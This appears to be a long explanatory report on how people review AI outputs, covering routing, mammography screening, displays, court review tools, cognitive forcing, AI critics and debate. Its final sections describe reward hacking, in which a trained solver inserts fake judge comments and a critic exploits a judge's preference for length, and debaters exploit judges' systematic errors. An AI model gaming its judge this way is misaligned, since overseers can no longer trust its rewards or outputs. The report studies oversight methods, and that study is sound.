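The AI and the caseworker are both perfectly calibrated. Each is 80 percent confident on 75 claims and right on 60 of them, and 60 percent confident on the other 25 and right on 15. Each is therefore right on 75 of the 100 claims, but trusting whoever is more confident gets only 60 right. In this office, it would be better to trust whoever is less confident, which would get 90 right.

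Nobody could discover that from the two confidences alone. The office would need past cases for which it knew the caseworker's answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer. Peng and colleagues allow one safe exception, in which a partner who is calibrated and completely certain can always overrule the other. So a caseworker could leave most decisions to the AI and step in only for obvious mistakes.

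The office also needs to know how good its reviewers are, and their behaviour can be a misleading guide. In Docyt's records, a profile that rewarded reviewers for working fast and rarely changing their minds gave an average score of 76.2 to those whose corrections colleagues mostly reversed, compared with 70.1 for those whose corrections mostly stood.

Expertise makes the problem harder still. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that a router must distinguish in fine detail between the cases the person handles better and those the system handles better, and that it can't fully do this if the person uses information the system can't observe. For example, a referee who hears a claimant explain why they left a job knows something that isn't in the file. The referee is most valuable in those cases, but the router can't identify them.

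Shi and colleagues' results show how hard it is to choose between the model's answer and the person's in each case. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of raters with a model. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the model or the raters alone, whichever was better. Some rules did help. Across all the test questions, the best rule for Sonnet and unaided raters was right 68.0 percent of the time, compared with 67.0 percent for Sonnet alone. Perfect choices between the two would have reached 79.1 percent, so the rule achieved about a twelfth of the possible gain.

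### Errors the AI is sure about

In the example with 1,000 claims, 16 errors remained in claims the caseworker never saw, so a better caseworker would not have caught them. Such confident errors can account for many of the corrections people could make. Shi's rule of comparing confidence kept Sonnet's answer when Sonnet gave the same one five times out of five. On unsafe robot tasks, this blocked 39 corrections that the raters would have made. With Gemini, a threshold rule sent only 54 of 3,163 questions to people and allowed 15 of the 418 available corrections. The missed corrections were concentrated in three datasets about unsafe actions and deception. In those datasets, three different routing methods all missed the same 59 percent or so of the corrections that people could have made.

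Reviewing only the cases where several AI systems disagree has the same weakness. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used eight set-ups of OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort about 1,200 questions to British prime ministers by topic. On 191 questions, all eight chose the same topic, but human coders had chosen a different one. Some of these may be the coders' mistakes, but a person reviewing only disagreements between the set-ups would have seen none of them.

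Yorke also found that a threshold's effect depends on the system around it. When she applied the same cut-off, a score of 0.99, to all eight set-ups, it flagged between 0.9 and 41.0 percent of the answers for review, although the set-ups' accuracy differed by only about two points. This was partly because some set-ups produced the score before reaching a final answer. An office that only reworded its instructions to the AI could change its reviewers' workload many times over without noticing a change in accuracy.

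Routing also makes its own mistakes hard to discover. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that a system that learns from human feedback gets that feedback late and only on some cases. If caseworkers see only low-confidence claims, the office learns nothing from their reviews about the high-confidence ones. It could also send caseworkers a random sample of high-confidence claims. If 2 percent of the decisions on those claims are wrong, a sample of 100 would contain about two errors, so the office would need a much larger sample and caseworkers who stay alert through long runs of correct decisions.

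### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden has tested routing in its national breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and the outcome is known. In the MASAI trial, which began in April 2021, an AI decided how many radiologists would read each scan. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

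The trial assigned 105,934 women at random to this arrangement or to the usual two readings. Its main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The final results appeared in January 2026 in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

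| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12 percent drop in AusDoc's headline is the difference between 1.76 and 1.55, and could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, and it did. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18, below the limit of 1.20 the researchers had set. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant and came from invasive cancers, with no such gain for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

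According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the AI-supported group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and its radiologists had 44.2 percent less screen-reading work.

Routing may not account for all of MASAI's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the AI also gave the radiologists decision support while they read. The trial compared the combination of routing and decision support with two unaided readings, so it can't separate the benefit of a second reading for risky scans from the benefit of the AI's help during reading.

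MASAI had advantages that a benefits office would lack. Its AI was very good at ranking scans by risk. In an earlier Norwegian study, *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, it gave the top score of 10 to 92.7 percent of the cancers found at screening. A missed cancer also tends to come to light because the woman falls ill and a doctor diagnoses it, but a claimant whom the office wrongly refuses may give up, and the error may go unnoticed.

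The Swedish rule was also cautious, since a radiologist still read every scan. The Norwegian researchers calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans with scores of 1 to 5. Radiologists would have had 54 percent fewer examinations to read, but would have missed 15 of the 949 cancers they had found at screening. In Sweden, the one radiologist who read a scan with a score of 3 could still catch a cancer in it.

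## What to show the reviewer

The tool can show a caseworker only a verdict, such as "refuse", or it can add a confidence score, an explanation or passages from the claimant's file. It can also set out several possible answers. All of these can make a caseworker feel better informed, but a useful display makes wrong outputs easier to detect. A display that only makes every output easier to accept reduces false overturns but also lowers the catch rate, much as telling caseworkers to overrule the AI less often would.

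### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared explanations with sources. They asked 308 American adults difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from an invented language model called Theta, which was right half of the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Every question had only two possible answers, so the results convert directly into catch rates and false-overturn rates:

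| Shown with Theta's answer | Catch rate | False-overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

The explanation made people accept more of Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources alone raised the catch rate and lowered the false-overturn rate. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of that gain in the catch rate. All the catch rates are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided.

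Explanations have this effect because a language model can write a good one for a wrong answer as well as a right one. Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT explain why each wrong answer was correct, and participants rated these justifications 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.52 for justifications of right answers. Explanations also made people less likely to say they would probably ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65 percent said this if they saw only the answer, compared with 28 percent if they also saw an explanation.

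Explanations did help when they contradicted themselves. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil, for example, gave the continent's population as 430 million and the country's as 213 million, which is about half. Participants caught 30.3 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 16.7 percent of those with consistent ones. Better models will probably contradict themselves less often, so reviewers can't count on this clue.

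Overall accuracy can make a poor display look good. If Theta were wrong only one time in ten and people reacted as they did in the experiment, adding an explanation would raise their accuracy from about 63 to 72 percent, even though they would catch fewer errors. Their accuracy would rise only because the explanation persuaded them to follow Theta more often, and Theta alone would be right 90 percent of the time.

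Sources are also of little use to people who don't open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. If a tool shows the relevant passage on the screen, reviewers can read it without clicking.

### Checking has to be cheaper than solving

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps the person verify the answer. In their example, an AI says that a maze has a way out. A person can check this only by solving the maze, but if the AI also draws the route, the person can trace it in seconds. This kind of check doesn't work equally well for every answer, because a route that goes through a wall is wrong but doesn't prove that there is no way out.

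Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed such a check. People and AI together did better than either alone in all five tasks where the explanation allowed it, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people performed just as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known.

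Most of the unhelpful explanations listed the factors that had influenced the AI. A judge who learns that a defendant's age and earlier arrests raised a risk score still can't check the prediction.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats over-reliance as the result of weighing benefits against drawbacks, including the effort of checking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task. It also cites research in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when shown part of a solution than when shown no explanation, and showing the complete solution worked better still.

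A caseworker can quickly check the statement that a job ended on 3 March if the tool shows the line in the employer's letter. Quotations are much less useful for finding what the tool left out, such as evidence elsewhere in the file that the claimant had good cause for leaving.

A confidence score gives the reviewer nothing to check against the file. It may still help, as the traffic lights seemed to in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. But *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes three earlier studies in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. In all three, people still accepted the AI's wrong advice when it came with a percentage for how similar the faces were.

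### Debt judgments in Los Angeles

When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court can give the plaintiff a default judgment. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6 percent of debt collection cases, so court staff are usually the only people who check the claim. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied how well staff check these claims and built a tool to help them. The plaintiffs in the cases they studied were debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and try to collect them.

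They began by auditing 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. Three trained law students independently checked each case, and the majority view on each legal requirement became the answer key. The court should have refused 4 percent of the judgments, for instance because the debt was too old or an essential document was missing. It should have reduced the sum in 10 percent and required the company to correct its filing first in 32 percent. The court had refused none of the 92 cases sampled from all requests, although six had defects serious enough for refusal.

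The tool, called the Default Assistant, checks seven requirements in five steps:

1. Software turns the filings, about 55 pages per case, into text and stores each page separately.
2. For each part of a requirement, a search selects the 4 or 10 most relevant pages.
3. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picks out the quotations and tables needed to decide.
4. A program looks for each passage in the original filing. It discards any passage it can't find and replaces the others with the filing's exact wording.
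5. The model uses the remaining passages to write "satisfied" or "not satisfied" with a short explanation. The reviewer can open the cited page, usually with the passage highlighted.

The fourth step keeps invented quotations off the screen, but a genuine quotation may still not support the conclusion, and the search may have missed a page that contradicts it.

Worledge and colleagues tested the assistant with 66 other law students. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes for each. Only some students, chosen at random, had the assistant.

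| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and debt not too old | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
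| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Sum requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

On average, the assistant raised students' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points from about 88 percent, a 6.0 percent improvement. They were also 25.9 percent faster, saving 12.8 seconds per requirement. Accuracy improved most on requirements where a reviewer has to search many pages for a particular fact, as the theory about checking and solving would predict. Students with the assistant also beat the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but by margins small enough to be due to chance.

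Most of the gain came from rejecting fewer valid filings. For the date of last payment, students caught 29 of 32 defects without the assistant and 31 with it, while wrong rejections fell from about 42 to 23. The assistant improved detection much more for excessive sums, where students caught 11 of 18 without it and 17 with it. Of the 11 defects serious enough to refuse judgment, students caught eight without the assistant and nine with it.

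The court approves almost everything, whereas the students in the trial were already inclined to reject cases. The trial therefore can't show how many more bad claims the court's attorneys would refuse with the assistant. The effect could be larger than it was among the students.

Students who used the assistant corrected most of its mistakes, but they still relied on it too much. On the same cases, students working without it tended to avoid more of these mistakes than the aided students corrected. This over-reliance affected only a few cases per requirement, and the aided students gained more from the assistant's correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones.

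The students were new to this work, used a checklist that the court doesn't have, and had more than twice the attorneys' usual time. A single session also can't show whether people would stop opening the citations after a few months. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court. No group of students saw the quotations without the verdict, so their trial doesn't show which of the two helped. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, however, evidence alone led to less over-reliance than evidence with a verdict and explanation.

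### What careful review would cost

The court sends up to 30,000 of these requests a year to its staff, and its attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each. That comes to 2,000 hours. In the audit, each student took an average of 14.1 minutes per case. At that pace, 30,000 requests would take 7,050 hours.

If an attorney can spend 1,600 hours a year on reviews, the court now uses the equivalent of one and a quarter attorneys and would need about four and a half. Hiring roughly three more would be a modest expense for a court of this size if they prevented most of its wrong judgments, which Worledge and colleagues estimate may number over a thousand a year. But debt cases are increasing, and companies that use AI to prepare lawsuits may file them even faster.

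If the assistant cut the 14.1 minutes by the same 25.9 percent, careful review would still take about 5,200 hours. The students in the trial worked faster than the auditors. At their pace, checking all seven requirements would take about 5.8 minutes without the assistant and 4.3 with it. At 4.3 minutes a case, the court would need about 2,100 hours, hardly more than it uses today. The court's present staff could therefore probably review cases as accurately as the students did, but not as carefully as the auditors did.

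### Deciding before seeing the advice

A tool can also delay its answer so that the reviewer has to think first. Researchers call such designs *cognitive forcing*. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of them with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Some people recorded a choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The simulated AI was correct for 75 percent of the meals.

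| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing undid less than half of the damage from wrong suggestions. It did not significantly improve overall accuracy, because people also followed fewer of the good suggestions. A warning that the AI was unsure did no better than an explanation alone.

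People rated the cognitive forcing designs 2.95 out of 5 for complexity, compared with 2.64 for the design that gave an immediate suggestion. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The cognitive forcing designs mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking, and those people also liked them less than the simpler designs. An office that chooses software by staff satisfaction might well reject the version that helps staff catch more errors.

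Later experiments disagree about whether recording a judgment first helps. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), trainee teachers in China read descriptions of classroom problems and chose both a teaching plan and the reason for it. With misleading AI advice, trainees who recorded their own answer first were right 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 37.3 percent for those who saw the advice first. With good advice, the figures were 65.2 and 66.2 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

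If that one-point loss is real, recording a judgment first improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than about 6 percent of cases. Half of the advice in Yan's experiment was wrong.

The results were worse in a trial with 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year medical students. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had them classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The AI's accuracy fell from 90 percent in the first ten recordings to 60, 50 and finally zero percent in the following sets of ten. In the last ten, physicians who judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer gave a correct final answer 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 64.6 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

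The accuracy of the physicians' initial judgments stayed about the same throughout, but their confidence fell. They had heard that the AI was 96 percent accurate, and Schlicker and colleagues suspect that this led them to doubt themselves instead of the machine. Afterwards, only six of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. Recording a judgment gives reviewers something to compare with the AI's answer, but they also need a reason to prefer their own judgment when the two differ.

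In another trial, doctors had similar overall scores whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after answering. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 doctors work through difficult cases with a version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw its opinion first scored 85 percent and took 631 seconds per case, while those who answered first scored 82 percent and took 688 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant. Doctors who answered first then pasted their answers into the system, which seems from the transcripts to have influenced the AI, even though it had been instructed to analyse the case independently. A tool can avoid this by running the AI before giving it the reviewer's answer.

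Reviewers who see advice only on request can miss good advice because they don't ask for it. In one of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, people asked for the AI's opinion on about a quarter of the pairs of photographs. They tended to follow the advice they asked for but missed good advice on the other pairs, so they were no more accurate overall than when they always saw it. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 people in which three cognitive forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

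How well people review may also depend on what the tool asks them to think about. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts for people reviewing AI-written plans and drafts. People judged whether there were errors more accurately when given the "Assumptions" prompts than when given the "WhatIf" prompts, but neither set was significantly better than no prompts.

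Requiring approval at each stage does not alone make people think. For *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), Islam, Sami and colleagues built a tool for reviewing scientific literature that stops at three points until the user confirms its work. After using it for about 15 minutes, 35 percent of 63 users still reported high trust in AI summaries that nobody had checked. This was a survey, so it doesn't show how carefully they checked the tool's work.

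Reviewers also need a way to say that they can't tell, which a benefits tool that offers only "approve" and "refuse" doesn't give them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice are less willing to suspend judgment, even when the advice is wrong, and that paying them for accuracy made them more willing to do so.

### Arguments for and against

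A tool can also present arguments for and against several answers without giving a verdict. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this with 450 people in Germany, who reported illegal posts on a simulated social network and had to choose the German law that each post broke. A third had no AI, a third saw one suggested law with a short reason, and the rest saw arguments for and against several laws. Each person with an AI received correct help once and wrong help once.

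| | One suggested law | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right law when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Chose the right law when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The arguments helped even though the researchers had slanted them. When the AI was wrong, the tool gave the wrong law stronger supporting arguments and played down the competing laws. The arguments helped most when the wrong law closely resembled the right one, and these errors also did the most damage.

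People who saw the arguments did not write better reasons for their reports. When the AI suggested too broad a law, they also chose severe measures such as removal more often (91.7 percent of cases compared with 81.5 percent), though this difference could be due to chance.

Showing several answers is not enough by itself. Shi and colleagues' raters caught fewer errors when Sonnet gave them three possible answers, with a reason for each, than when they worked alone. Sonnet gave only reasons for its answers, while Sekwenz's participants also saw what counted against each law. That may explain the different results, but the two experiments also made different comparisons. Some tools go further by having two AIs argue with each other.

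The benefit also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the 4.7-point loss with correct advice is real, showing the arguments leads to more correct reports only when the AI is wrong in more than about 14 percent of cases. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest showing the arguments only in uncertain or risky cases, such as when the model's confidence is low or the user disagrees with its suggestion.

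## AI critics and debates as help for the reviewer

A caseworker may read a 60-page file without noticing that the AI overlooked a doctor's letter on page 31. If somebody points out that the letter gives good cause for leaving the job, the caseworker can check it within a minute. Confirming a flaw is often much easier than finding it. An *AI critic* searches another AI's output for mistakes and reports them to the reviewer. In a *debate*, two AIs defend opposing answers, and each can win by exposing the other's mistakes. The tool that Sekwenz and colleagues tested did not use a debate, because one AI wrote the arguments for and against every law.

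### How a critic works

An office would use a critic in four steps:

1. An AI produces an output, such as a draft ruling or a computer program.
2. A second AI, or the same one with new instructions, reads the task and the output and looks for mistakes.
3. It writes a criticism that says where the mistake is and why it is one. For a program, this might be an input that makes the program fail.
4. The reviewer checks the criticism against the file, or runs the program on that input, and then decides what to do with the output.

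The criticism has to be specific, since a reviewer can't check a remark such as "this ruling seems weak".

In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI built an AI critic for code written by language models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites this work as evidence that AI criticism helps people find bugs, but notes that critics also report problems that don't exist. The paper also cites an earlier study of summaries, which found that larger models are better critics but produce outputs that are harder to criticise.

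A critic's false reports matter more as the AI under review improves. Suppose a critic flags 80 percent of wrong outputs and 10 percent of correct ones. If the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, the critic reports 40 real errors and 95 false ones. If the AI makes only 10 errors, the critic reports 8 real errors and 99 false ones. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in twelve out of thirteen reports will probably start to ignore the critic, as nurses do with alarms.

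More recent models still disagree about what deserves a flag. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) compares three models that audited the same 300 solutions to science problems for shortcuts, meaning solutions that reach the right answer without the reasoning the problem is supposed to test. The Gemini and Claude models each flagged about 26 percent of the solutions and largely agreed with each other. GPT-5.2 flagged 46 percent because it treated rules meant to tighten the criteria as permission to flag more. Switching critics could therefore nearly double reviewers' work without any change in the outputs under review.

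The auditors' remaining errors were mostly misses on problems beyond their own ability. The instructions also mattered, because when a critic looked for incorrect steps instead of shortcuts, only about 42 percent of the solutions it flagged were shortcuts. A solution can take a shortcut with every step correct, for example by finding a number through repeated trial instead of the intended analysis. Similarly, a critic that checks a draft ruling for misquoted laws may find nothing wrong with a ruling that accurately applies the wrong law.

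### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, when all three worked at OpenAI. Two equally capable AIs defend opposing answers to a question and reply to each other's arguments. A judge who knows less than either AI then decides which answer is correct. If developers use the debate for training, the winner gets the reward. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

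Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* how an OpenAI team pursued the idea in late 2019. The team wanted evaluators to get correct answers from experts without being experts themselves. Caseworkers are in the same position as those evaluators when an AI knows the regulations better than they do.

A debate can save the judge a lot of work by narrowing a large disagreement to a small one. Suppose an AI states the total of 1,024 payments that a benefits office made last month, and the total is wrong. The judge has no time to add up the payments. The AI's opponent asks for separate totals for the first 512 payments and the last 512. If these add up to the false total, at least one of them must be false too. The opponent picks a false one, and the AI has to split those 512 payments in the same way. After ten rounds only one payment is left, and the judge compares the AI's figure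 for it with the bank record.

Irving and his co-authors proved a general version of this. With ideal debaters, a judge who has little time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes.

### What debate assumes

In the example, the opponent could find the false half by adding up the payments, but errors in other arguments are harder to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses the case in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into parts that are too hard to check. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which part is wrong, so to the judge the opponent appears to have no answer.

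*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes rules under which the opponent picks parts of an argument on which the conclusion strongly depends, and the judge checks those parts. The opponent has to understand the argument well enough to pick them, but it does not need to know which part is wrong. This works efficiently when, roughly, few separate changes could each reverse the conclusion. It works poorly for an argument with 1,000 steps that all have to be right, because an opponent that can't tell which step is false would have to have the judge check most of them.

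*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, refers to a suggestion that debate only helps judges above some minimum level of ability. Debaters can narrow an argument down to its last, smallest step, but this doesn't help a judge who can't follow that step.

The judge's mistakes must not be systematic either. If judges err at random on 20 percent of questions, a majority of three will be wrong on only about 10 percent. But if all three hold the same misconception, they will make the same mistake, and asking more people like them won't help. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists several sources of systematic error, including people's prior beliefs, limited attention and moral blind spots.

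A debater rewarded for winning has a reason to look for the human judge's systematic mistakes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the same institute, proposes letting the opponent rewrite a small share of the judge's answers. A statement would then win only if the argument for it still held after those changes. It is hard to decide which set of questions this share should be measured against. People might be wrong about only 1 percent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might bring them mostly questions from that 1 percent.

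*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else a developer would have to show before relying on debate to train a highly capable system. According to its online summary, the developer would need good human input, a solution to the problem of uncheckable arguments, and guarantees that training explores enough possible behaviour. Even then, the argument covers only situations where a single mistake does little harm.

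### Debates with human judges

Early experiments on debate hid a text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters could read and quote a passage, and the software highlighted exact quotations so that the judge could trust them. Debate worked better than a single adviser, at least when the debaters were people. But Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage in such experiments shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding evidence, which a tool that displays quotations can also do.

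Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates in which the judges lacked knowledge of the subject rather than access to a document. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about technologies such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The false statement was that the country had only funded research and then dropped the idea as unworkable.

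Participants chose a statement and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one statement, which was false half of the time. The study collected 507 human judgments in five experiments, and these two provided 172 of them:

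| | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

With debate, 19 people switched from the false statement to the true one and four switched the other way. With the single adviser, about as many people switched in each direction, and they became much more confident without becoming more accurate. The same could easily happen to a caseworker who consults one persuasive AI.

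The 16-point rise for debate is less impressive than it looks. The people who read debates started below the 50 percent expected from guessing and ended only a little above it. They finished about nine points ahead of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance with groups of this size. The participants could not look anything up, and no outside expert had checked the statements. The questions were also short and factual, so the task differed from reviewing a long file.

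Readers' confidence was a better guide to whether they were right after a debate than it usually is. Carro and colleagues found that among all participants who had read a debate on the statement in question, 61 percent were right, compared with 74 percent of those who reported a confidence of at least 75. An office could send a case to a second person when the first is unsure after reading the debate.

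Combining several judges improved the results further. The researchers formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Giving more weight to the votes of more confident people raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent, a gain of only two groups each time. Letting people discuss a case did not help. Accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it.

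Majority voting amplifies judges' existing tendency to be right or wrong. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, by Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, restates Condorcet's jury theorem, under which adding independent judges raises accuracy if each is right at least half of the time. Three independent judges who are each right 41.3 percent of the time would reach a correct majority in only 37 percent of cases. If each were right 57.6 percent of the time, the majority would be correct in 61 percent. A jury therefore helps only if something else, such as a good debate, has already made its members more accurate than chance.

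### When the judge is an AI

Developers often use an AI in place of a human rater because it is cheaper and faster. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to several AI judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although this could be due to chance, and a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Many of the AI judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did.

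In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which a weaker AI judge benefits. A stronger model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it. In the debates, a second copy of that model chose whether to agree with the solution and gave its reasons. The judge could see the whole problem and had to say whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with having only the solution's author argue, using a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. They also examined how often judges who reached the correct verdict had checked the solution for themselves:

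| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in score with debate | Judge checked, author only | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |

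Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the criticism. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the three that benefited were also the most capable. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions.

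In the pairings that benefited, the judge's catch rate rose by 7 to 10 percentage points while its false-overturn rate stayed about the same. This improvement suits training, where wrong approvals do the most harm.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, the judges' scores hardly changed. One independent criticism may therefore help as much as a full debate when a reviewer is checking a single output. A second adviser was not a substitute for a critic, since on the programming tasks a judge who heard from two independent advocates of a solution did no better than one who heard a debate.

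### Training with debate

Developers can also train a model by rewarding it for winning debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts serve as the rewards. *Reward hacking* means learning to get high rewards without doing the task well.

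The researchers trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model judged the solutions, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. In the ordinary setup, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate, the trained model also played a critic that argued against the solution. The judge voted eight times on each problem. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

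Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. It learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic, and by 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers. The critic also kept accuracy at its peak for much longer. This matters more than the two extra points because, on tasks without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

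This worked only after the researchers limited the critic's length. Without a limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will learn to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

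Even with a limit, a critic trained with a weaker judge that could not reason at length often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made that judge more reliable and improved the solver's accuracy. Rebuttals may therefore be useful in training with a weak judge, even though they added nothing when Elasky's judges checked finished answers.

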